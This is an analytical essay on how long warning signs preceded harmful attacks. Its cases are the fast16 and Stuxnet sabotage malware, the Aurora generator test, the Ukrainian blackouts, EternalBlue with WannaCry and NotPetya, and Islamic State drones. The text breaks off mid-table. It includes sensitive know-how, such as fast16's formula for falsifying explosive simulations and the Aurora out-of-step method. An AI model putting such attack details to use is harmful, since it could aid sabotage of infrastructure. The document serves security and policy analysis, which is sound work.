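Another piece of malware, fast16, corrupted engineers' calculations instead of attacking machinery directly. It is slightly older than the first trace of Stuxnet. *fast16* (2026), a report by SentinelOne, the security company that deciphered the malware, says its main component was built on 19 July 2005 and the program that carried it on 30 August 2005. According to The Hacker News (2026), somebody uploaded a copy on 8 October 2016 to VirusTotal, a website that checks suspicious files with many antivirus programs. The name surfaced in 2017 in a leak of hacking tools from the US National Security Agency (NSA), beside a note to the agency's hackers that read "Nothing to see here – carry on". Researchers inferred that the United States or an ally had made fast16.

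Juan Andrés Guerrero-Saade, a SentinelOne researcher, found the VirusTotal copy of fast16 in 2019 while searching for old malware that contained an engine for the programming language Lua, a feature of several sophisticated state tools. *Newly Deciphered Sabotage Malware May Have Targeted Iran's Nuclear Program* (2026) recounts that most of the specialists who looked at fast16 took it for a rootkit, software that hides an intruder. Guerrero-Saade and Vitaly Kamluk announced fast16's real purpose in April 2026.

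The following month, Symantec's *Fast16* (2026) identified two of the programs it tampered with, LS-DYNA and AUTODYN, which engineers use to simulate crashes and explosions. Fast16 interfered only with simulations of high explosives. Its main routines for the two programs did nothing until the simulated material reached 30 grams per cubic centimetre, a density that uranium reaches only under the shock of an implosion bomb. In LS-DYNA it then scaled down the stress values, which represent pressure, along a slope from 100 per cent of the true figure at a density of 30 to 1 per cent at 60:

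Altered value = true value × [1 − 0.99 × (density − 30) ÷ 30]

Symantec's test reached a density of 33, at which the formula removes about 10 per cent of the value, not counting any later effects in the simulation. Fast16 also copied itself to other computers on the network, so an engineer who repeated the calculation on a colleague's machine would probably have got the same wrong answer.

David Albright, the physicist who heads the Institute for Science and International Security, considers Iran the likely target. He thinks the engineers would have wasted time and money fixing a design that had nothing wrong with it, according to Zero Day's *Experts Confirm the Fast16 Malware Was Sabotaging Nuclear Weapons Tests*. This is plausible, but nobody has documented a delay and Symantec does not know how the users reacted, so Fast16's effect remains unknown.

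SentinelOne dates fast16 to at least five years before Stuxnet, which is right if Stuxnet is dated from its discovery. The gap is about two months if Stuxnet is dated from the domain registration, and Zero Day treats the two as contemporary parts of one campaign. Even so, if Iran had found and understood fast16 in the autumn of 2005, it would have learned, about two years before Stuxnet reached Natanz, that somebody was tampering with its nuclear computing.

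### How long the traces went unread

| Hidden trace | Came into being | Recognised | Interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| fast16's main component | July 2005 | April 2026 | 20 years 9 months |
| fast16's carrier program | August 2005 | April 2026 | 20 years 8 months |
| Copy of fast16 on VirusTotal | October 2016 | April 2026 | 9 years 6 months |
| Stuxnet 0.5 control domain | November 2005 | February 2013 | 7 years 3 months |
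| Stuxnet 0.5 sample on a public scanner | November 2007 | February 2013 | 5 years 3 months |

Zero Day dates the VirusTotal upload to October 2017, which would shorten that interval by a year. The earlier date fits SentinelOne's remark that the file had been on VirusTotal for nearly a decade.

The two intervals of more than 20 years are the least useful for judging how well anyone was looking, because as far as anyone knows, only the attackers and their victims could have examined fast16 before the upload. The archive copies are a fairer test. Researchers took two to three years to find fast16 on VirusTotal and about seven more to understand it, so misreading the file delayed them longer than overlooking it. The antivirus programs were little help, since only one flagged the carrier program as malicious in 2026, and with limited confidence.

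Iran got no warning from these traces. The domain was registered 43 to 56 months before the first well-established damage, but it appeared to belong to an ordinary small advertising business. The sample came 19 to 32 months before the damage and was far more revealing, because it contained the labels of the equipment it targeted. Someone would still have had to pick it out, decrypt it and understand both Siemens controllers and centrifuges. The sample also came too late to prevent the first attack if Zero Day is right that a Dutch mole installed Stuxnet at Natanz in the autumn of 2007. If someone had analyzed the sample promptly, Iran would have had at best 19 months to prepare for the versions that changed the centrifuges' speed.

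The attackers had much better evidence because they tested Stuxnet in the United States in early 2006 and showed the results to President George W. Bush, who authorised the operation. Iran could not have seen that test, and at the plant the replayed readings hid the most ordinary sign of trouble, a gauge showing abnormal pressure. There were hidden traces at Natanz, but no known first indicator and so no usable lead time. Stuxnet was discovered only after it had spread beyond Natanz and made other computers crash.

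### The Aurora generator test

All the generators on a power grid turn in step. If a circuit breaker briefly disconnects one, it loses its load and speeds up. If the breaker then closes while the generator is out of step, the grid forces its rotor back into step. Control Global's *18 years later* explains that the further out of step the generator is, the worse the damage. Idaho National Laboratory damaged a small motor this way in 2006. In March 2007, it repeated the experiment at full scale for the US Department of Homeland Security (DHS) and damaged a 27-ton diesel generator. The full-scale test was called Aurora.

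Writers disagree about how much hacking the Aurora test involved. Slashdot's *How 30 Lines of Code Blew Up a 27-Ton Generator* takes its title from a Wired account, while Control Global's *Not all cyberattacks are malware incidents* (2020) maintains that no code was needed because the experimenters used existing settings on the protective relays, the devices that open and close breakers to keep equipment safe. Either way, the test showed what somebody in control of the relays could do, but not how an outsider would get that control.

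DHS told a small group of industry representatives about the vulnerability in the same month. A representative from NRECA, the association of American rural electricity co-operatives, later testified that DHS had strictly forbidden the group to share even the unclassified details. The representative could not tell key colleagues or the co-operatives that might need to change their relays. In June 2007 the North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC), which sets reliability standards for the grid, sent utilities an advisory with immediate and longer-term measures, but compliance was voluntary.

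News reports made the Aurora test public in September 2007, and *The Cyber Threat to Control Systems*, from the U.S. House of Representatives, records a hearing on it soon afterwards. The technical documents stayed secret until 2014. According to Waltman's *Aurora*, DHS then released 840 pages and a video to someone who had asked about an unrelated series of cyberattacks with the same name.

Utilities did little with the advisory at first. NERC testified in October 2007 that 75 per cent of the identified vulnerabilities had been addressed, but then failed to produce data to support the figure, according to Dark Reading's *Regulatory Holes Could Leave US Power Grid Open to Attack*. In May 2008 the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission told Congress it was still examining whether the industry had dealt with the problem (FERC, 2008). The commission then audited 30 utilities and found that only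 two or three had adequately protected themselves, Congressman John D. Dingell told a hearing 15 months after the advisory (Dingell, 2008, *Statement of Congressman John D. Dingell, Chairman*).

The regulator could do little to hurry them. A 2005 law allowed it to enforce mandatory standards, but NERC had to propose them after open consultation, as Kelliher, then the commission's chairman, explained in *Summary of Testimony of The Honorable Joseph T. Kelliher* (2008). The commission could approve a proposal or send it back. Open consultation is reasonable for ordinary engineering rules, but it is badly suited to a flaw that the government wants to keep secret. The secrecy probably also slowed the voluntary response, because engineers had to justify spending money on a danger that few of them could examine.

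### The Ukrainian blackouts

On 23 December 2015 intruders cut power to about 225,000 customers of three Ukrainian electricity companies. They used stolen staff passwords and the companies' own control systems to open circuit breakers at dozens of substations. They also corrupted the software in some substation equipment and wiped computers, which slowed the recovery. Crews restored power within hours by operating the breakers by hand. This was the first publicly confirmed blackout caused by a cyberattack, and it was large enough to count as harm at scale.

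In December 2016 a second attack blacked out part of Kyiv for about an hour. Wired, as quoted on Slashdot, describes the attack as apparently designed to damage electrical equipment as well as cut the power.

| Disclosure of Aurora | Lead time to the December 2015 blackout | Lead time to the December 2016 attack |
|---|---|---|
| Test, known to DHS and a few industry representatives, March 2007 | 8 years 9 months | 9 years 9 months |
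| Advisory to North American utilities, June 2007 | 8 years 6 months | 9 years 6 months |
| News reports, September 2007 | 8 years 3 months | 9 years 3 months |
| Release of technical documents, 2014 | 12 to 23 months | 24 to 35 months |

Aurora was an actionable warning, but of a different attack from the one in 2015. It showed a method, reconnecting a machine out of step, and the devices that made it possible. NERC was able to recommend countermeasures within three months. The 2015 intruders opened breakers and left them open, so a relay that blocked out-of-step reconnection would not have prevented the outage.

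For the 2015 blackout in Ukraine, Aurora was a weak signal that hostile control of breakers could be dangerous. Restricting utilities' remote access to their breakers was sound advice and would have helped against both methods. But it goes well beyond what the experiment showed, because the experimenters started with control of the relays, while the Ukrainian intruders had to steal it. None of the 8 years 9 months between the experiment and the blackout therefore counts as usable lead time.

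The 2016 attack is a closer match, because the attackers apparently meant to break equipment. An equivalent attack on a North American utility in the same month would have come 9 years 6 months after NERC's advisory. Two or three of the audited utilities had protected themselves within 15 months, so the usable lead time would have been at least 8 years 3 months. Ukrainian companies did not receive the advisory, and their warning arguably began with the news reports, or even only with the documents released in 2014.

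It is less clear whether anyone has used the Aurora method to destroy a machine. Control Global's *Aurora is being ignored despite attacks and incidents* (2020) claims that an incident at Iranshahr, Iran, was an Aurora attack, and reports a second independent confirmation. There is no evidence that other engineers can check, so the Aurora case stays open, with a lead time of at least 19 years 9 months as of December 2026.

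### Recent attacks and faster analysis

Attacks on industrial controls since the start of 2025 have mostly done limited damage. In April 2025 intruders opened a valve at a dam in Bremanger, Norway, for about four hours. Nobody was hurt, and the Norwegian authorities blamed pro-Russian hackers. On 29 December 2025 attackers struck more than 30 wind and solar farms in Poland, along with a large plant that supplies heat and power. They disabled some of the farms' controllers by corrupting the built-in software, much as intruders had done to substation equipment in Ukraine ten years earlier. The farms lost contact with the grid operator but kept generating. Investigators had publicly described the attack in Ukraine, so the Polish operators had a decade's warning of the technique.

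Undeciphered files may become more useful as AI makes them easier to analyse. When Kamluk presented fast16 in April 2026, he reported that five leading AI models working alone had failed to analyse it correctly. At best they classified it as a rootkit, the same mistake most human analysts had made. AI models did much better as assistants. Red Sky Alliance's *Beyond Vulnerability Discovery* (2026) describes how someone with less experience than Kamluk used Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 to do in eight to ten hours what had taken him three weeks.

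By July, SentinelOne had turned the investigation into an eight-stage test that gave the models new evidence at each stage to see whether they would correct earlier conclusions. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol completed it in all three runs. In one run, it proposed that fast16 was harmless compatibility software, because some of the patterns fast16 searched for also appeared in unrelated programs. It then checked whether the matches together formed a working set of changes, found that they did so only in LS-DYNA, and withdrew the idea. Human analysts supervised the work, and SentinelOne's *AI vs AI* (2026) reports that two of six model families finished the test, both with real errors along the way.

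Those runs began with a file that experts already knew was important. Searching an archive requires choosing which files to examine, and antivirus verdicts would have been little help in finding fast16. Guerrero-Saade found it by looking for an unusual technical feature. Cheap analysis makes that approach more practical, because a researcher can have many more odd files examined, even if most turn out to be unimportant. If such a search had led researchers to work out what the Stuxnet sample did within weeks of its submission in November 2007, Iran might have learned of the sabotage more than two and a half years before it did.

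## The stolen Windows exploit behind WannaCry and NotPetya

The 2017 leak that revealed the name fast16 also contained working tools for breaking into Windows computers. One of them was EternalBlue, and four weeks after the leak attackers were using a modified version to lock up hospital computers. EternalBlue is an exploit, which is code that uses a flaw in a program to make a computer do something its owner never intended. A patch is a change to the program that removes the flaw. A worm is malware that copies itself from one computer to the next without anybody having to open a file. EternalBlue attacked the part of Windows that shares files within an organisation, so a worm carrying it could spread through a large network very quickly.

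Nearly all the signs in this case have an exact date, which makes it possible to work out usable lead time to the day.

### From the listing to the outbreaks

A group calling itself the Shadow Brokers began publishing stolen NSA tools in August 2016. On 7 or 8 January 2017 (accounts differ), the group offered a set of Windows tools for sale and listed their names and version numbers. They included DoublePulsar, the back door that EternalBlue installs. In February Microsoft cancelled its monthly patch release for the first time, citing a last-minute problem. It released a patch for the EternalBlue flaw on 14 March. The Shadow Brokers published the tools on 14 April. According to emptywheel's *The Shadow Brokers Vulnerability Equities Process* (2017), a blog post written that day, hackers already had several of them working.

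WannaCry broke out on 12 May, encrypting files and demanding a ransom on more than 200,000 computers in at least 100 countries. That evening a security researcher activated a kill switch in the worm's code, which stopped it from locking more machines. NotPetya followed on 27 June, starting from a tampered update to a Ukrainian accounting program. It looked like ransomware, but it mainly destroyed data. The American and British governments later blamed North Korea for WannaCry and Russia for NotPetya. Each outbreak was large enough to count as harm at scale.

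| Sign | Date in 2017 | Days to WannaCry | Days to NotPetya |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shadow Brokers' listing | 7 January | 125 | 171 |
| Microsoft's patch | 14 March | 59 | 105 |
| Public leak of the tools | 14 April | 28 | 74 |
| WannaCry | 12 May | – | 46 |

The January listing was a weak signal to most people. It showed that strangers had some of the NSA's Windows tools, but a hospital's IT manager could not have learned from it which flaw to fix. The patch was the warning they could act on, because it identified the flaw and provided the fix.

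Microsoft's patch was specific enough to act on, though it didn't prove that an attack was coming. The English health service's IT agency issued a special alert about it within three days. There is still a case for counting the warning from the leak on 14 April instead. Microsoft releases patches every month, and until the leak few customers had a reason to think this one was exceptional. Mike McNerney, a former Pentagon cybersecurity official, complained that no senior official had told the world how serious the flaw was. An organisation that took no notice until the tools were public had 28 days before WannaCry and 74 days before NotPetya.

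### What the NSA knew

The NSA knew what every tool on the January list could do, so the list gave the agency an actionable warning 96 days before the leak, by emptywheel's count. Emptywheel argues that an intelligence agency that receives such a detailed list should warn the affected companies.

The NSA had known about the danger for much longer. Goodin's *Fearing Shadow Brokers leak, NSA reported critical flaw to Microsoft* summarises a Washington Post report based on anonymous former officials and employees, who said the agency had used EternalBlue for more than five years. Early versions crashed so many of the computers they attacked that staff called it EternalBlueScreen, and hackers needed a senior supervisor's approval for each target. Some officials discussed whether the flaw was dangerous enough to reveal to Microsoft. One former employee said that if a target had discovered the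 exploit and turned it on the United States, the whole Department of Defense would have been vulnerable. But EternalBlue was extraordinarily good at extracting secrets, and a patch would have cut off much of that intelligence.

It is not clear when the NSA told Microsoft about the flaw. A former senior official said that after the first leak, in August 2016, the Obama administration decided that the agency would alert the affected companies. The Post reported that the NSA warned Microsoft after learning that EternalBlue had been stolen, early enough for the March patch, but gave no date. Microsoft would not confirm the warning. On the day EternalBlue leaked, the company said that only reporters had contacted it about the released materials, which does not rule out an earlier warning about the flaw itself. Microsoft's cancellation of its February release is consistent with difficulty finishing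 the patch but does not prove it.

Without that date, outsiders can't tell how much of the delay was due to the NSA and how much to Microsoft. Microsoft took at most 66 days to produce the patch if the warning followed the January listing, but about seven months if it came in August. Either way, the NSA's warning, though late, gave Windows users a month to install the patch before the leak. If the agency had stayed silent, Microsoft might not have started work until the leak on 14 April, 28 days before WannaCry.

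### The warnings to English hospitals

*Investigation* (2018), by the United Kingdom's public spending watchdog, the National Audit Office, describes how the National Health Service (NHS) in England handled these warnings. The NHS had 236 trusts, which run hospitals, ambulances and other services, and nearly 8,000 general practices. Each was responsible for its own cybersecurity. NHS Digital, the national IT agency, could send alerts and inspect trusts that asked for it, but could not order anyone to fix anything.

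In 2014, as Microsoft was ending support for Windows XP, the Department of Health and the Cabinet Office wrote to NHS trusts, saying it was essential to have "robust plans" for moving to newer software. They offered temporary help until April 2015. In July 2016 two official reviews warned that cyberattacks could cut clinicians off from patient records. The department published its formal response a year later, two months after WannaCry. A smaller ransomware attack in October 2016 led the Northern Lincolnshire and Goole trust to cancel 2,800 appointments, and WannaCry infected the same trust seven months later.

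NHS Digital sent alerts on 17 March and 28 April 2017 asking trusts to install Microsoft's patch. The National Audit Office describes these as warnings to patch "to prevent WannaCry". Nobody could have known that name in March, but the advice was right. Trusts had 56 days from the first alert and 14 from the second to install the patch before the attack.

The department had no formal way to check whether anyone had followed the advice until 12 May, when the attack was already under way and NHS England asked every provider to confirm by midnight that it had installed the patch or dealt with the infection. By then NHS Digital had inspected 88 trusts and none had passed, which gave it good reason to doubt that an emailed alert would be enough. Its own review found that the organisations that acted on its advice mostly had fairly good security already. The vulnerable ones tended to overestimate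 how ready they were.

WannaCry disrupted at least 80 NHS trusts. It locked staff out of devices at 34 of them. The other 46 were disrupted because they shared systems with an infected trust or had shut down their own as a precaution. (The National Audit Office first reported 81 and 37, then revised the figures.) The worm also infected 595 general practices. NHS England identified 6,912 cancelled appointments and estimated the total at about 19,500. At least 139 patients with urgent referrals for possible cancer had their appointments cancelled, and five trusts had to send some emergency patients elsewhere. Trusts reported no harm to patients through the ordinary channels, but nobody counted the diverted ambulances.

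The attack could have done more harm, but it began on a Friday, when most general practices were about to close for the weekend, and the kill switch was activated that evening. NHS bodies later found that computers at 21 more trusts had tried to contact the web address that served as the kill switch, though some of those trusts may have caught the worm after it had become harmless.

### Usable lead time for a prepared and an unprepared organisation

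The weekend after the outbreak gives some idea of how fast an organisation can patch its computers. By the evening of Sunday 14 May, two days after WannaCry began, 3,486 general practices, or 44 per cent, had the necessary patches. Some had presumably installed them earlier, and the rest had help from IT suppliers working through the weekend. Three days is a fair estimate of how long patching takes an organisation that knows what computers it has and can update them centrally. It is also the shortest deadline in the US government's current guidance on the most dangerous flaws, according to VulnCheck's *State of Exploitation 1H 2026* (2026).

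No equivalent figure exists for the trusts that WannaCry infected, except that 59 days was not enough for them. *Exploited Flaws Typically Take Three Months to Patch, Moody's Finds* (Poireault, 2026) reports that the credit rating company found a median time of 87 days to patch flaws known to be in use by attackers. That is a rough stand-in, since it dates from nine years after WannaCry and covers many kinds of flaw. It probably understates how long the worst-prepared trusts needed, because half of the flaws took longer to patch.

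Microsoft released the patch 59 days before WannaCry. A prepared organisation that started that day needed 3 days to finish, which left 56 days of usable lead time. An unprepared one needed 87 days, so it would have finished 28 days after the attack began.

| Organisation | Started work | Usable lead time before WannaCry | Usable lead time before NotPetya |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prepared (3 days) | Patch, 14 March | +56 days | +102 days |
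| Prepared (3 days) | Leak, 14 April | +25 days | +71 days |
| Unprepared (87 days) | Patch, 14 March | −28 days | +18 days |
| Unprepared (87 days) | Leak, 14 April | −59 days | −13 days |

The 84-day difference in response time between prepared and unprepared organisations mattered more than the month between the patch and the leak. A prepared organisation could have waited out that month and still finished patching in good time, while an unprepared one would have been four weeks late even if it had begun at once. Even a trust that needed eight weeks to patch its computers would have been ready for WannaCry if it had started when the patch was released.

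Besides using the stolen exploit, NotPetya took passwords from infected computers and used them to log in to others, so a single unpatched machine could endanger patched ones on the same network. An organisation that had patched nearly everything was fairly safe from WannaCry but could still lose a lot to NotPetya. To make full use of the 105 days of warning before NotPetya, it also had to limit what an attacker could reach with a stolen administrator's password.

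### Old scanners and slow patches

Hospitals have good reasons to be slow to update some equipment. An MRI scanner may have Windows XP built in, and the trust usually cannot update it without the manufacturer. NHS England and NHS Digital said that manufacturers' support was often poor. Some clinical programs ran only on Windows XP. A patch can also stop a scanner from working, which can delay a diagnosis straight away in order to prevent an attack that may never happen.

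The objection is even stronger for machines running Windows XP, because Microsoft had stopped issuing patches for XP and made an exception only after WannaCry struck. The 59 days therefore do not apply to those machines. Their warning was the 2014 letter, which came 29 to 40 months before the attack. That was long enough to replace many computers, but perhaps not a scanner that a hospital expects to use for a decade.

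Old equipment explains only a small part of what happened in the NHS. About 5 per cent of NHS computers and medical devices still ran XP on the day of the attack, and most of the infected devices ran Windows 7, for which the March patch was available. The worm infected 1,220 pieces of diagnostic equipment, 1 per cent of the total, though that leaves out machines that staff disconnected to protect them. Trusts could also have isolated their XP machines from the rest of the network. Trusts can do this without the manufacturer, though staff may then have to carry scan results by hand.

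The need for testing is a better excuse for delay on ordinary computers. A large hospital should check that a patch does not break its clinical software, and trusts that had merged were often running many different versions of Windows. Infected trusts tended to be big, with 23 of the 34 employing more than the median number of staff. Yet a prepared hospital could have spent a month testing after the alert and still finished 26 days before WannaCry. These difficulties justify weeks of delay on most machines and years on a few, but they do not justify leaving a Windows 7 computer unpatched and unprotected for the 59 days between the patch's release and WannaCry, when an alert had arrived on the third day.

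### How quickly attackers use new flaws

Fifty-nine days would be generous today. The longest-running statistics come from Mandiant, a security company that Google owns, and measure "time to exploit". Help Net Security's *Defenders must adapt to shrinking exploitation timelines* explains that the measure covers exploitation before as well as after the patch. For *n* flaws that attackers are known to have used:

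Mean time to exploit = sum of (date of first known exploitation − date of patch) ÷ n

A flaw that attackers use before a patch exists, called a zero-day, contributes a negative number.

| Period | Mean time to exploit |
|---|---|
| 2018–2019 | 63 days |
| 2020 to early 2021 | 44 days |
| 2021–2022 | 32 days |
| 2023 | 5 days |
| 2024 | −1 day |
| 2025 | −7 days (estimate) |

The first three figures come from Duo's *Attackers are getting faster at exploiting flaws*, the fourth from CPO Magazine's *Mandiant*, and the last two from Help Net Security's *Attackers are handing off access in 22 seconds, Mandiant finds*. In *M-Trends 2026* (Kutscher, 2026), a Mandiant executive interprets the latest figure to mean that attackers now routinely attack before a patch exists.

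That is true of many flaws, but patching can still prevent harm when the average is negative. Suppose attackers use one flaw 30 days before its patch, another two days after and a third seven days after. The mean is −7 days, although two of the three patches came before the attacks. EternalBlue is an extreme example. If the NSA's own use counts, it was exploited more than five years before its patch, yet hospitals had 59 days after the patch to protect themselves from WannaCry. Spies have reason to use a secret exploit sparingly, so mass attacks may come only after the flaw is public. Mandiant's average does not measure the time until those attacks.

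Some of the fall may also reflect better detection. CPO Magazine notes that companies have become better at spotting zero-days, so earlier averages may have missed many of them. Victims often never disclose when an attack began, or give only the month or quarter. The choice of method makes an even bigger difference. The Zero Day Clock, a public tracker, counts from a flaw's publication in the US vulnerability database and treats every negative value as zero when it calculates medians. Its median for 2018 was 771 days, according to Resilient Cyber's *The Zero Day Clock Is Ticking*, while Mandiant's mean was 63. The Clock's median had fallen to 84 days by 2021. Both series fell steeply, so it is fairly certain that the time shrank, but neither series shows precisely how fast.

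The figures for 2026 are just as far apart. In the third quarter the security company Rapid7 found an average of three days between disclosure and exploitation, with 71 per cent of the exploitation it tracked starting within a week, according to Pogorelec (2026), in *71% of vulnerability exploitation starts within a week of disclosure*. Rapid7 was tracking 43 serious flaws that attackers had newly begun to use. VulnCheck looked at all 495 flaws added to its list of exploited ones in the first half of the year, however old they were, and found a median of 80 days from publication to the first evidence of exploitation. The median had fallen from 120 days in 2025, even though the share of zero-days, which attackers were using on or before the day of publication, also fell, from 28.9 to 23.4 per cent.

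Greig (2026), in *Google*, reports that Google counted 141 exploited flaws from January to August 2026, compared with 127 in all of 2025. Google attributed the increase more to faster attacks on serious flaws than to new zero-days, with AI helping attackers work out from a patch which flaw it fixes.

If a flaw follows Rapid7's average, a prepared organisation with a three-day response has no usable lead time, and an unprepared one is 84 days late. At VulnCheck's median, the prepared organisation has 77 days to spare and the unprepared one is 7 days late. Nobody knows on the day of disclosure which kind of flaw it is. Most are neither, since for every 1,000 flaws published in the first half of 2026, VulnCheck added only 14 to its exploited list. A hospital that treated every patch as an emergency would spend most of its effort on false alarms and would sometimes break equipment unnecessarily.

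Protections that work before anyone has identified the flaw avoid much of this problem. The National Audit Office found that NHS trusts could have kept WannaCry out by managing their internet-facing firewalls properly, even without the patch. A trust that had done so in 2016 would have been protected without knowing about EternalBlue.

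## Small commercial drones and the Islamic State

The small drones that the Islamic State used had no flaw to repair, unlike the Microsoft software that EternalBlue exploited. The group, which seized large parts of Iraq and Syria in 2014, bought ordinary quadcopters (drones with four rotors), fitted them with a simple release mechanism and dropped grenades from them. By then, experts had been warning for more than a decade that terrorists might arm remote-controlled aircraft.

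### Warnings from 1993 to 2008

*Remotely Piloted Innovation* (Rassler, 2016), a study for the Combating Terrorism Center at West Point, the US military academy, dates the first known case to late 1993 and early 1994. Aum Shinrikyo, a Japanese doomsday cult, wanted to kill the leader of a rival Buddhist group with the nerve agent sarin, and bought remote-controlled helicopters of a kind that Japanese farmers use to spray crops. The helicopters crashed in tests, and the cult apparently used trucks instead.

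The seller, who was best placed to notice, asked whether the buyers wanted spray tanks and was told they already had their own. The answer was odd, but it hardly proved a plot. An American speaker recounted the exchange at a government seminar in July 1995, about a year and a half after it happened. By then the cult had released sarin on the Tokyo subway without using any aircraft.

In June 2002 Christopher Bolkcom, an analyst at the research service of the US Congress, told a Senate subcommittee that drones and cruise missiles might appeal to terrorists because they were fairly cheap, could be obtained in several ways, and had a good chance of getting past air defences. That August, Colombian troops found nine model aeroplanes in a guerrilla camp and concluded that the rebels had meant to fill them with explosives. In October a trade magazine published a count by Louis Mizell, a former US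 intelligence officer, of 43 cases involving 14 terrorist groups.

Mizell's count is less alarming than it sounds, because it covered every kind of remote-control delivery system that a group had "threatened, developed, or actually utilized", and only some of these were drones. In 2016 Rassler counted only drones, applied stricter tests, and accepted 13 individual cases and four sustained programmes over 23 years. He rejected several often-repeated stories, including a rumoured al-Qaeda plot against the 2001 G8 summit.

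Governments responded to the early warnings. The Missile Technology Control Regime, a group of countries that restrict exports of missiles and large drones, agreed in 2002 to look for ways to keep controlled technology from terrorists, according to NTI. Gormley and Speier (2003) raised the possibility that terrorists would convert unarmed drones or small manned aircraft into crude weapons. In September of that year, Congress asked its audit office to investigate the controls on cruise missiles and drones, as Gormley later recounted. But the regime's limits are based on range and payload, and hobby drones are too small to be covered, so tightening export controls of this kind would not have stopped anyone from getting a quadcopter.

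In November 2004 the Lebanese group Hezbollah flew a drone over northern Israel for 15 to 30 minutes. Israeli radar reportedly missed it, though residents heard it. The aircraft was probably a version of an Iranian military model, so it belongs with the long-range drones that states supply. Its flight was therefore poor evidence of what a group could do with a drone bought in a shop.

The most careful early assessment came in 2008 from the RAND Corporation, an American research institute. RAND took an attacker's perspective and compared drones and cruise missiles with alternatives such as suicide vests, car bombs and mortars for several types of attack on the United States, according to DefenceTalk's *Evaluating Novel Threats to the Homeland* (2008). It concluded that they were a "niche threat". An attacker might choose a drone or cruise missile to get over a guarded perimeter, but a simpler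 weapon would usually do. SpaceNews reported that the study recommended police work and efforts to stop the technology spreading, because interceptors were expensive and could protect only small areas.

### The Islamic State's preparations

In June 2013 Iraqi authorities arrested five members of the group that later became the Islamic State and accused them of planning to spread sarin and mustard gas with remote-controlled helicopters. Nobody has independently verified the plot.

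Much firmer evidence appeared in August 2014, when the Islamic State published aerial footage of a Syrian air base it had just captured. The footage was filmed from a DJI Phantom, a popular Chinese-made quadcopter, and showed publicly that the group was using shop-bought drones in battle, though only as cameras. Between June 2015 and February 2016, four research organisations published reports on drone use by terrorists and other armed groups. One, by Robert Bunker for the US Army War College, outlined possible future attacks by single drones, groups of drones and swarms.

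The Islamic State was already planning to use drones as weapons. The Combating Terrorism Center (2017) analysed 21 of the group's documents, apparently all from 2015, including two forms that drone operators had filled in after flights. The form listed six mission types, including "Bombing" and "Explosive Plane", and its equipment checklist included a bomb ignition system. Both completed forms recorded training flights, so they are evidence that the group intended to attack with drones, but not that it had done so.

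These forms, created in 2015 and recognised in January 2017, are a hidden trace. Vera Mironova, a researcher travelling with an Iraqi unit, found them in a former drone workshop in Mosul. She said in a New York Times article, preserved by News Sniffer, that the Iraqi soldiers were not interested in the papers. She sent them to West Point herself.

In mid-December 2015 a post on a Kurdish militia's Facebook page described two Islamic State drones near the Syrian town of Kobane. It said fighters had shot one down and watched the other, which was loaded with explosives, blow up. Nobody confirmed the account. In February 2016 investigators from Conflict Armament Research, which traces weapons, found an abandoned workshop in Ramadi, Iraq, where the group had been building fixed-wing drones. The workshop also contained parts of a portable anti-aircraft missile. The organisation's report on the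 Islamic State's armed drones came out in October 2016, so most people learned of the workshop at about the time the drones caused their first deaths.

### The IBACS purchases

Some of the group's suppliers had been buying equipment from ordinary retailers since 2014. Siful Haque Sujan, a Bangladeshi who had run IT businesses in Wales, and his brother Ataul Haque Sobuj used a set of companies called IBACS as a front. Rassler (2018), in *The Islamic State and Drones*, reconstructs their orders from exhibits in an American terrorism case. Between October 2014 and August 2015 they bought drone parts, rocket components and counter-surveillance equipment from at least nine companies in the United States and Canada, usually through PayPal.

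Several orders look suspicious even without hindsight. Sujan used aliases such as "Peter Soren" and had many of the goods sent to Sanliurfa, a Turkish city about an hour's drive from a border town that the Islamic State controlled. On 24 March 2015 he placed the same $1,376 order for drone parts with one company 12 times, spending more than $16,000. In May he ordered six motorised mounts, which can aim cameras, lasers or antennas, from another company for delivery to Cardiff, and the $18,000 payment came from Istanbul.

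Each seller could see only its own orders. PayPal handled payments to several of them and might have connected the accounts, although Sujan's false names would have made this harder. One company canceled an order for ten GPS bug detectors because the delivery address differed from the PayPal account's. In July 2015 the Turkish authorities held a parcel of rocket flight computer test kits and returned it to the seller. Neither incident seems to have led anyone to the rest of the network. The purchases appear to have been legal, and the public could read about them only through the prosecution of Mohamed Elshinawy, an American whom the brothers had paid to carry out an attack. The judge's opinion in that case dates from March 2018, about a year after the bombing campaign peaked.

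A seller's suspicion did not always stop a sale. In December 2002 a man working for Lashkar-e-Taiba, a Pakistani militant group, tried to buy an autopilot for model aircraft from an American company. The general manager noticed that he was in a hurry and reluctant to fill in forms. The law required no checks on a domestic sale, but she asked him export-control questions and checked lists of banned buyers. His name was not on them, so the company sent him the autopilot.

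The purpose of the IBACS orders was also unclear. Rassler, drawing on correspondence with an FBI agent, reports that the equipment was believed to be for a programme to counter the sophisticated drones that the United States and others were flying over the group's territory. The aiming mounts and bug detectors fit that explanation well. Even an analyst who had seen the whole list in 2015 could reasonably have predicted an attempt to blind or track American drones, and would have had little reason to expect the group to drop grenades on Iraqi soldiers. The orders were therefore a weak signal of the attacks that followed.

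A drone strike killed Sujan in Syria on 10 December 2015, and within days police in Britain, Bangladesh and the United States had arrested several people linked to the brothers. This disrupted the network but did not end it. Sobuj had moved to Spain, where he set up another company and appears to have focused more on buying commercial drones and the parts needed to arm them. Spanish police arrested him in September 2017, after the attacks had peaked.

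The group probably had other suppliers. Conflict Armament Research traced nine drones recovered in the field to seven sellers in countries including Turkey, India and Kuwait. None of these sellers had sold to IBACS. The sample is small, but it suggests that shutting down IBACS in 2014 would at most have delayed the bombing campaign.

### The first deaths and the peak

In October 2016 Kurdish fighters in northern Iraq shot down a small drone and took it back to their base to examine it. A bomb disguised as a battery exploded, killing two of them and seriously injuring two French soldiers. These were the first confirmed deaths from a terrorist group's armed drone. International Review lists an earlier attack, in which an exploding drone wounded three Turkish soldiers during Turkey's operation in northern Syria, which began in late August 2016. Counting those injuries as the first harm would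 shorten the lead times below by less than two months.

Within months the group was using quadcopters to drop bombs. In spring 2017, during the battle for Mosul, it carried out 60 to more than 100 such attacks a month in Iraq and Syria. The threshold for harm at scale here is 60 bombing attacks in a month, and "spring" in the table means March to May. Some of the counts behind those figures appeared in February, so the group may have passed the threshold a few weeks earlier.

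| Sign | Who could see it at the time | Lead time to first deaths, October 2016 | Lead time to peak, March–May 2017 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aum Shinrikyo's helicopters, late 1993 to early 1994 | Seller | About 22½ to 23 years | About 23 to 23½ years |
| Bolkcom's testimony, June 2002 | Public | 14 years 4 months | 14 years 9 to 11 months |
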